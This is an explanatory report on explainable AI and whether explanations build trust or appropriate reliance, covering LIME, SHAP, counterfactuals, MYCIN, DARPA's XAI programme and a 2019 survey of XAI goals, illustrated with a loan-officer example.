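# Explainable AI and Trust: Do Explanations Make People Act on AI Advice?

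## What is explainable AI, and what do trust and reliance mean?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that give people reasons or details to help them understand how an AI system works. Most of this research concerns machine learning, in which a program learns rules for prediction from past examples. Lenders use such programs to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In many of these settings, the program's output is AI advice, which a person may accept or reject when making the final decision. Much of the interest in XAI comes from the hope that people who understand the advice will trust and use it.

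A loan officer at a bank has to decide whether to refuse a $92,000 loan for a business venture. The applicant is 34, earns $92,000 a year, rents a home and has no earlier default on file. The bank's AI system puts the probability of default at 94%, but that figure alone gives the officer nothing to check. The officer is imaginary, but the application and the prediction come from a worked example in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a study of credit scoring by Pratama and Tseng (2026).

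### Black boxes and models that people can read

A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow from input to output by inspecting it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons: the calculation is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or a company keeps it secret. The loan officer's system is too complicated for her to understand even if she looked at every number in it. It runs four collections of decision trees, with 300 to 500 trees in each, alongside a neural network, and then a second, smaller network combines the five results.

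Some models are understandable by design. In logistic regression, each fact about the applicant has a fixed weight, and the model adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the XAI programme of the US military research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observe that decision makers can understand such a model and defend it to shareholders and regulators, but cannot do the same with a deep neural network. Readable models can also be more elaborate than logistic regression. When the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to explain loan-default predictions, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presented a model that adds up risk scores in two layers and that people could read as a whole.

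The other approach keeps the black box, a model that is not understandable by itself, and uses a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of it. The prediction may be wrong, and the explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached it.

The usual reason for a bank to accept that second risk is that black boxes are thought to be more accurate, which Rudin disputes. She argues that complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared facts. In Pratama and Tseng's results, however, the black box did better. Among 6,517 test applications, it missed 364 of the 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 people who repaid, while logistic regression missed 473 and wrongly flagged 570. This comparison does not settle the dispute, because it uses one dataset and other readable models could probably do better than a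 plain logistic regression. But it would give a lender a reason to keep the black box and ask for explanations of it.

### What the loan officer would see

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms, and they would put quite different things on the officer's screen.

A feature attribution gives each fact about the applicant (each "feature") a score for how far it pushed this prediction up or down. She would see something like a bar chart, with a long bar for the size of the loan and a shorter one for renting, both pointing towards default, and small bars for income and the business purpose pointing the other way. LIME and SHAP produce most of the attributions in the credit literature this report uses as an example.

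*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the real application, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction. It then adds the facts about the applicant one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each fact's effect over all possible orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average prediction is 22%, the applicant's is 70%, and only loan size and income matter. If loan size is added first, it raises the prediction by 38 points to 60%, and income adds the other 10. If income is added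 first, it raises the prediction by 18 points to 40%, and loan size adds the other 30. Loan size therefore scores 34, the average of 38 and 30, and income scores 14, the average of 10 and 18. The average prediction plus the scores always equals the applicant's prediction, which here is 22 + 34 + 14 = 70.

LIME and SHAP calculate different things, so they can disagree about the same model. Across the applicants for whom Pratama and Tseng computed scores, the two methods had eight of their top ten features in common but ranked them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP.

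A heatmap applies the same idea to text or images by colouring the parts that counted most. If the bank's system also read the applicant's business plan, the officer would see certain words highlighted. Rudin objects that heatmaps show which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog look nearly the same, though one shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

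An explanation by similar past cases would show the officer earlier applicants who resemble this one, and what the model predicted for them or how their loans turned out. Which cases it shows depends on what "similar" means. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) uses rules to find the matches. One rule covers 700 people who had a poor risk estimate from an outside source and were using more than 73% of their revolving credit. The model predicted that all of them would default. This consistency matters to customers, who might otherwise find someone who fits the stated reason but still got the loan.

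A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered a model's result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a person earning £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. Often several different changes would have altered the result. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest one, and it is more useful if the applicant can actually make that change. The explanation covers only how the model's result would change, without describing the model's internal workings or claiming that higher incomes cause people to repay.

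Finally, the officer might get a few sentences of written reasons. Today a language model usually writes them, either explaining its own answer or putting another model's attribution scores into words. Pratama and Tseng built a system of the second kind. For this applicant, its text attributed the high risk to age, income and home-ownership status, and added that the intention to start a venture increased the risk further. The text reads well, and a loan officer would probably agree with it.

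### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most of that text was wrong about the model. According to the attribution scores that the language model received, or on which its prompt was based, the applicant's age, income and business purpose all lowered the predicted risk. The size of the loan, equal to a full year's income, had by far the largest score, but the text omitted it. Pratama and Tseng caution that this is a single audited case from a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters and gives no failure rate. It does show that a language model given the right scores can still report them incorrectly.

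Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two, because a person judges an explanation by comparing it with what she already believes about the subject. The loan officer knows that new ventures are risky, so an explanation that mentions this risk sounds right to her whatever the model did. She needs the explanation because she cannot follow the model's calculation, so she cannot check the explanation against it.

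If a user makes better decisions with an explanation than without one, that doesn't prove much about whether the explanation shows how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

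Rudin goes further and argues that a post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model. An explanation can predict the model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation that cited the person's race could match many of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but they draw a milder conclusion. They argue that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, in which cases, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

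Measuring the degree is hard. Researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem. The recent evidence on language models is mixed. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), language models ranked the factors behind a credit model's predictions without being given reference scores, and their rankings agreed only partly with those computed from the credit model itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers help other models predict their behaviour. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. These explanations contain real information about the model, though as Rudin's example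 shows, an explanation can predict outputs well and still give a false account of the reasons.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead an applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an applicant's record of earlier default ranks sixteenth of seventeen features in importance, but the bank's own loan grade, which ranks second, already takes that record into account. An explanation could therefore describe the model accurately but leave out an earlier default that was the reason for the applicant's bad grade.

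### Trust and reliance

Whether the loan officer believes the explanation, and whether she then acts on the advice, are matters of psychology and behaviour. Trust here means a person's attitude that a system will serve them well in situations where its failure could harm them. The wording varies, but most XAI research builds on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust in automation. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) discusses this definition. Trust involves uncertainty and vulnerability, so the question of trust would hardly come up if the officer had nothing to lose from a bad loan. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with a series of statements about the system, then combine the answers into a score.

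Trust is also different from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that people often trust untrustworthy systems, and that no system is so good that everyone will trust it.

Reliance is the behaviour of making a final decision that follows the AI's advice. Here the advice amounts to "refuse", and the officer relies on it if she refuses. Whether she was right depends on what the applicant would have done with the money.

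| | The applicant would have defaulted (advice right) | The applicant would have repaid (advice wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses the loan | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| She grants the loan | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Over-reliance can be very common. In a lending experiment reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw no explanation followed 62% of the wrong recommendations on average. The experiment used an older system and did not require participants to have lending expertise.

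Outside an experiment, the officer may never learn which column her case belongs in, because once she refuses the loan nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers avoid this problem by using cases whose outcome they already know. It is harder to decide how to count a refusal that matches the advice when she would have refused anyway, because the advice may have changed nothing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that they handled this differently. Ten judged only the final decision, and another ten looked at the cases in which the person and the AI had initially disagreed.

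Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can trust a system without relying on it in a particular case. Suppose the officer would give the system top marks on any questionnaire, but she has also met this applicant and seen a signed contract with his first large customer, which is not in the data. She grants the loan because, on this application, she has more confidence in her own judgement than in the system. Visser and colleagues cite an early study of automation with the same pattern, in which operators left the automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

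Her colleague thinks the system is poor, but he has forty files to finish by the evening, and the bank demands a written justification every time someone overrules the AI. So he follows the AI's advice and refuses the loan. He relies on the system without trusting it, but anyone who looked only at his decisions would think he trusted it.

Researchers have also confused trust with reliance, or at least used the word "trust" for both. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 that each set out to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a machine's help, counted how often they followed its advice, and reported that explanations increased trust. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, gave them a questionnaire, and reported that explanations left trust unchanged. Both results could be true,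 because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

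## Why were explanations expected to build trust?

Researchers had linked explanations to trust long before those two experiments, going back at least to work on expert systems in the 1970s. These programs gave advice by applying rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. A group at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, to advise physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing drugs to treat them.

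### MYCIN and its explanations

MYCIN reasoned with if-then rules and asked the physician for any facts about the patient that a rule needed. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall that explanation was an early goal but not the main one. Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to find errors in the program. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly explain to a physician why the program was asking a question.

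A 1973 essay by Gorry, whose group at MIT had built a program to diagnose kidney failure, further strengthened the Stanford group's interest in explanations. Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand. The Stanford group found it intuitive that explanations would also encourage ordinary physicians to accept a program's advice.

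Within about two years, Randall Davis had replaced Shortliffe's command with two others, WHY and HOW. In a simplified example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A physician who types WHY sees the rule that uses this fact to help identify the bacterium. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning and shows that MYCIN needs the bacterium's identity to choose a drug. HOW moves down the chain, to the steps that support a conclusion.

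MYCIN's explanations were faithful in a way that post-hoc explanations often are not, because they showed the rule the program was using. Physicians could still find them unhelpful because the rules left out the medical knowledge that justified them. A physician could see which rule MYCIN had applied without learning why the conclusion followed. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces this problem to the way the rules compressed deeper models of disease. MYCIN also did not keep track of the conversation and sometimes misinterpreted what a physician wanted to know.

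None of this weakened the belief that explanations would persuade physicians to accept these programs. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues stated as a general principle that both experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) observed that developers of expert systems increasingly regarded explanation as important for getting their programs accepted.

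Some evidence for this soon appeared, though only of what physicians said they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer system that advised them, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, so the physicians would apparently accept some mistakes from a system that could explain its reasons.

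The survey was weak evidence for the intuition of MYCIN's developers, though they took it as confirmation. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 physicians at or affiliated with Stanford, most of whom did not reply. More importantly, nobody in the survey had to decide whether to follow a computer's advice about a patient. MYCIN never went into clinical use, so its developers could not find out whether its explanations would make physicians act on its recommendations.

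### From rules to deep learning

Expert systems had a more basic weakness than their explanations. They proved too brittle for the complexity of the real world, Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Machine learning produced much better predictions, but a deep neural network has no written rule to show a user who types WHY.

Researchers worried that people would not use a model or a prediction they did not trust, and Ribeiro and colleagues opened their 2016 paper on LIME with that warning. They cited earlier findings that explanations had made people more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated advice. They also distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The first kind of trust is close to reliance, so their definition blurs the difference between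 trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

DARPA made a similar case for funding research. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told prospective applicants that AI systems would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to users.

### The chain from explanation to better decisions

These arguments assume that an explanation helps a person understand the system, that understanding leads to trust, that trust leads to use, and that use leads to better decisions. MYCIN's developers, for example, thought that people who understood how a system had reached its conclusions in several test cases, and found the process reasonable, would be more likely to trust it in new cases.

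An explanation can help the loan officer understand her bank's system only if it is faithful enough to be worth understanding and short enough for her to take in. These requirements can conflict. If hundreds of facts contribute to a prediction, a complete list of scores would be useless to her, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out. LIME therefore limits how many facts it shows, which makes its account of the model less exact. The officer also needs time to read the explanation and enough background knowledge to make sense of it. MYCIN's rules, for example, required such knowledge.

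Understanding the system will increase the loan officer's trust only if she approves of what she finds. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A doctor who learned that a model was using ID numbers would rightly trust it less. This step also requires that the loan officer's trust comes from understanding. If a fluent paragraph reassures her, she may trust the system more without understanding it any better.

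More trust will lead the officer to use the system more only if a lack of trust was holding her back. The physicians whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed also wanted to reach a system at any time and place, and ranked this second only to explanation. People may not use a system that takes ten minutes to log into, however much they trust it. They may also follow advice they don't trust, as the officer's colleague does with forty files to finish.

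Whether using the AI more improves the officer's decisions depends on how good its advice is and which advice she follows. In a hypothetical example, the officer alone decides 70 of 100 applications correctly, and the AI gives the right advice on 80. If she trusts it completely, she gets 80 right, which the bank could achieve without her. To do better, she has to override more wrong recommendations than right ones. If she overrides 15 recommendations and 10 of them were wrong, she gets 85 applications right, but if only 5 were wrong, she gets 75.

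Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone, as when she gets 85 right. An explanation that makes her trust all the AI's advice more, whether right or wrong, can only move her towards the AI's score of 80. If the AI had been right less often than she was, following it more would have made her decisions worse.

### The user experiments in the LIME paper

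Ribeiro and colleagues tested parts of this chain in three experiments. They used text and image classifiers from 2016 or earlier, which were much simpler than current AI, and they did not ask participants to make decisions using advice on each case.

Two of the experiments used a program that sorted posts from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but partly because of accidental clues. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the posts used for training, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers also removed many of the accidental clues and trained a second version, which was less accurate on the discussion posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

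The researchers then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six posts, with up to six important words highlighted for each program, and chose the program they thought would work better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 participants in each, to compare two explanation methods (LIME and a simpler one) and two ways of choosing posts (at random or for variety).

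Participants were good at identifying the better program in all four versions, and did best with LIME and the varied selection. Someone who looked only at accuracy on the discussion posts would have picked the wrong program. But all four versions included explanations, so the experiment did not measure how well people would have chosen after reading the posts alone.

In the next experiment, participants tried to repair the worse program by marking words that it should ignore. The first round had ten participants, and the researchers retrained the program separately for each. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting programs, and a third round produced 250 programs. Each program took just under 11 minutes of human work over the three rounds, and accuracy on the web pages improved even though the participants never saw those pages. People can evidently use explanations to find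 faults in a model, which is a good reason to want explanations even if they don't build trust.

The researchers asked people whether they trusted a model only in the experiment with photographs. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier therefore learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

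The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts of the image had influenced each prediction, and answered the questions again.

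| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped most of the students understand the classifier, and their trust fell, as it should have, because the classifier was bad. This result supports the hope that explanations can help people decide when to trust a system, but not the simpler hope that explanations make people trust AI more.

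The experiment was also small, and it had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The only classifier was a bad one, so students were right to become more suspicious, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept their trust in a good one.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's software toolkit. The programme aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because DARPA wanted users to know when a system would succeed and when it would fail. Explanations that increased trust in a bad system would have worked against that goal.

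DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue from a program that searches large collections of images, video and other data, and often raises false alarms. The other was an operator who gives missions to an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, and has to know when it can handle a task. Eleven research teams built systems for one or both of these settings. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was responsible for evaluation. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, co-wrote one of the essays describing the psychology team's methods.

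In the psychology team's version of the causal chain, an explanation changes the user's mental model, which is her picture of how the system works. This can lead her to trust or mistrust the system at first, and then to trust and rely on it appropriately as she learns what it can do. The team planned to measure her understanding, performance and satisfaction separately, to avoid mistaking a pleasant explanation for a useful one.

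The programme also started from the assumption that accurate models are hard to explain. Gunning illustrated this in 2016 with a graph that put deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. He labelled the graph "notional", meaning that it did not plot measurements. Gunning and Aha later wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Rudin disputes this for some kinds of data.

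DARPA hoped to reduce the tension in three ways. Some teams changed deep learning so that the networks learned features people could recognise, and others built models with a more readable structure. The third approach was to approximate a black-box model from the outside without changing it, as LIME does.

One of the programme's results suggests that work on explanations need not reduce accuracy. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was using the right parts of a picture, and corrected some of its predictions. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This doesn't refute the supposed trade-off, because better predictions don't show that users found the classifier easier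 to understand.

### How DARPA tested explanations

The evaluation plan for the first phase was more careful than the LIME experiments. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions, in which users would work with a system without explanations, the same system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, or a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations would isolate the effect of the explanations. Comparing it with the leading system would show whether users did better with a more accurate black box.

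In this phase each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments, which made the results hard to compare. Gunning had originally planned to give all the teams common test problems afterwards. By 2019 a team at Rutgers University had found that explanations helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions about familiar kinds of images, and SRI International had reported that its visual explanations substantially improved users' performance. Both teams tested systems they had designed themselves.

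Turek counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies as of July 2021. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. All of them used systems that predate the current generation of AI. Turek's summary gives the main conclusions without effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the results but not how much difference the explanations made.

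Users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone, which agrees with what physicians had told Teach and Shortliffe forty years earlier. In both cases, though, people may like an explanation without deciding any differently. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. If that holds up, explanations helped mainly by leading people to doubt the AI, much as they had with the wolves and huskies.

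In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw chest images together with examples chosen to show how an algorithm recognised a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition, so they had gained some understanding of how the algorithm behaved. This comparison doesn't show how much of that understanding came from the examples, or whether the radiologists would make better diagnoses with the algorithm's help.

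The clearest gain in trust that Turek reports came from combining explanations with advice from people. In Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, people could give the system advice as written rules, and it changed its driving accordingly. This increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The cars also drove more safely with the advice, so people may have trusted them more because they drove better or because people had some control over them. Neither reason requires people to understand how the system works.

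## What did Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say explanations are for?

While DARPA's teams were still running their user studies, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 contributions to explainable AI. Their paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2020. They wanted to give newcomers a reference work, so they defined explainable AI and classified its methods. They also listed the goals that researchers gave for explaining a model, and trust was one of the less common goals.

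### A definition that depends on the audience

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from Gunning's description of the DARPA programme's aims. They objected that it covers understanding and trust but leaves out other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking whether a model is fair or would work on a different problem. The objection is slightly unfair to Gunning, who was describing what one funding programme would build, but his description would be too narrow as a definition of the field. For example, an auditor who suspects a model of discrimination wants an explanation without particularly wanting to trust the model.

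Barredo Arrieta and colleagues based their own definition on a dictionary's, in which an explanation is the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. Which details are worth giving, and whether they make anything clear, depends on who receives the explanation. The group therefore concluded that an AI system is explainable, for a given audience, if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

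By this definition, the bank's system could be explainable to the data scientist who built it but not to the loan officer. The same is true of much simpler models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which people who received statistical results as probabilities estimated the outcomes correctly in 10% of cases, compared with 46% for those who received natural frequencies, such as "10 out of every 100 people".

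The definition doesn't explicitly require the details to be true of the model. The group discusses accuracy elsewhere as the "approximation dilemma", which is that an explanation has to be simple enough for its audience without losing the model's essential features. But someone who applied only the definition could easily end up checking only whether the audience found the explanation clear. The paragraph that Pratama and Tseng's language model wrote about the loan applicant would have passed that check, although most of it was wrong.

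### Three levels of transparency

The group's main classification separates transparent models, which people can understand as they are, from models that need a post-hoc explanation. Transparency has three levels, and a model at a stricter level also meets the requirements of the looser ones.

The strictest level is simulatability, which means a person can work through the whole model and reach its prediction herself. The loan officer could do this with a decision tree that asks five questions about an applicant. If the tree grew to several hundred questions, she could no longer follow it as a whole. It would still be decomposable if she could understand each input, number and calculation separately.

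Now suppose the questions use complicated combinations of facts that mean nothing to her. The tree is no longer decomposable, but it can still have algorithmic transparency, the loosest kind. This means that someone with mathematical tools can analyse how the model gets from input to output, and so work out how it would behave in any situation. The group thinks deep neural networks lack even this kind of transparency. Training adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and the range of possible settings is too large and complicated for anyone to examine completely.

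Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count six types of model as transparent, including logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by a vote among the most similar past cases. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are not transparent in their scheme, so the bank's system, which combines both, would need a post-hoc explanation.

Sorting models this way fits awkwardly with a definition that depends on the audience. In their summary table, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for logistic regression, but they accept in the text that people without statistical training may need it, usually as a chart. A developer can use the table to see which models are likely to be hard to understand, but not to tell whether a particular loan officer will understand one of them.

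### Six kinds of post-hoc explanation

For models that are not transparent, the group distinguishes six families of explanation.

| Family | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Words or symbols that describe how the model works or account for its result | A neural network that learns to describe the content of images |
| Visual explanation | A picture of the model's behaviour | Individual conditional expectation plots, which show how a prediction changes as one input changes |
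| Local explanation | An account of how the model treats one limited range of cases | LIME |
| Explanation by example | Cases that illustrate what the model has learned | A neural network together with a program that retrieves similar past cases |
| Explanation by simplification | A simpler model that imitates the original | A single model that learns from the answers of a collection of trees |
| Feature relevance | A score for the influence of each input | SHAP |

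To explain the bank's system by simplification, a developer could generate thousands of loan applications, record what the system predicts for each, and train a small decision tree to reproduce those predictions. The officer would then read the tree. As Rudin warned, though, the tree could match the system's predictions while using different reasons.

In the example of a neural network with a retrieval program, researchers instead use each feature's importance in the network to decide which past cases count as similar. The officer would then see applicants who resemble hers in the respects that mattered to the network's output.

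The six families overlap. LIME is a local explanation because it covers only cases near the one in question, but it is also a simplification because it fits a simpler model to those cases. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations under feature relevance, even though a counterfactual such as "the bank would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000" doesn't score any features. Some of the text methods are also doubtful as explanations, because a network's correct description of a photograph as showing a dog in snow doesn't reveal whether a classifier used the dog or the snow.

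Because so much of the research concerned deep learning, the group added a second classification for it, which they adapted from an earlier survey. It has three categories:

- Methods that explain how a network processes its input, and so why a particular input leads to a particular output. LIME belongs here.
- Methods that explain what information a network contains. In network dissection, for example, researchers run a large number of images through a network and look at which ones most strongly activate each unit, to find out whether the unit has become a detector for some recognisable concept.
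- Networks whose design makes their own behaviour easier to interpret. RETAIN, a network for data that arrive in sequence, fits this description because it has a built-in mechanism for picking out the past events that influenced its prediction.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compare explaining a network to debugging a program. A programmer can trace what the program did, which is like explaining the network's processing, or inspect its stored data, which is like explaining the information the network contains. The loan officer needs something like the trace because she is deciding about one applicant. A developer who suspects that the network has learned to recognise applicants' ethnicity would do better to inspect the information it contains.

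### Nine goals, with trust well down the list

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed completely agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. They sorted the aims into nine goals and named the main audiences for each. The last column below counts the papers they cite under each goal.

| Goal | What an explanation should do | Main audiences | Papers |
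|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Give people information about the problem and the model's inner relations | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | Show the model's limits, so that people can reuse it or its findings elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Help non-technical people take part in developing the model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
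| Confidence | Show how stable and reliable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Expose bias and help prevent unfair use | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Give confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 9 |
| Interactivity | Let users adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
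| Causality | Suggest causes and effects that researchers can test further | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Show whether the model has captured private information | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

The table covers 134 different papers, many of which appear under several goals. Of these papers, 83% appear under informativeness and 7% under trustworthiness. Only three appear under trustworthiness alone. The LIME paper, which has "trust" in its title, also appears under informativeness, transferability and accessibility.

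These numbers are a rough guide, because the 134 papers are about a third of the literature the group reviewed, and the group doesn't explain how it assigned papers to goals. Informativeness is also such a broad goal that nearly any work on explanations could count towards it. A researcher who wrote only about extracting rules from a neural network may still have hoped that the rules would make people trust the network more. Even so, the table makes it hard to argue that most XAI research set out to build trust. Much of it aimed more modestly to find out what a model was doing.

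The group's account of informativeness starts from the user's decision. A model doesn't solve quite the same problem that its user faces, so the user needs information to connect the two. The bank's system, for example, estimates the probability of default, while the loan officer has to decide whether to lend. She may also need to consider what the bank would lose if the applicant defaulted and facts she knows about the applicant that aren't in the system. But most of the papers under this goal were about relations inside the model. Even a complete description of those relations could leave her unsure what to do about the loan.

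### Reservations about trust

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers regard trustworthiness as the main aim of an explainable model, but they have doubts. They describe trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended on a given problem. This description blurs trust and trustworthiness, but their doubts apply to both.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that a model doesn't become explainable merely because it induces trust. A bank could make its staff trust a system by giving it a polished screen and a confident tone, without helping them understand how it worked. A trustworthy model also need not be explainable. If the bank's system had predicted defaults accurately for ten years, under varied economic conditions, staff would have good reason to trust it even if nobody could tell them how it reached its answers. The group adds that trustworthiness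 is hard to quantify, which makes it a poor test of whether an explanation has worked.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think that any explainable model should be trustworthy. But at least under their own definition of explainability, Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of wolves and huskies is a counterexample, because the explanations made it clear to most of the students that it relied on snow. If only trustworthy models could count as explainable, nobody could use an explanation to discover an untrustworthy one.

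The group also keeps some of the older optimism about trust. Their introduction states that people are generally reluctant to adopt techniques they can't directly interpret and trust. They cite only one paper for this, on explainable AI for designers, from a 2018 games conference, which is weak support for a claim about people in general.

### Responsible AI

In the last part of the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues insist that XAI "does not suffice on its own" and that organisations also have to deal with fairness, privacy and accountability. They call this wider set of requirements Responsible AI. One of their main examples is a set of principles from Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company where two of the survey's twelve authors worked. Under these principles, AI should be fair and explainable, benefit people and handle their data carefully. The same requirements apply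 to suppliers.

Explanations can help a bank notice when its lending model may be unfair. A postcode can reveal a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity, so a model that never receives ethnicity can still discriminate by using postcodes. SHAP could alert the bank to this possible problem by showing that an applicant's postcode raised her predicted risk, but the bank would still have to decide what fair treatment requires.

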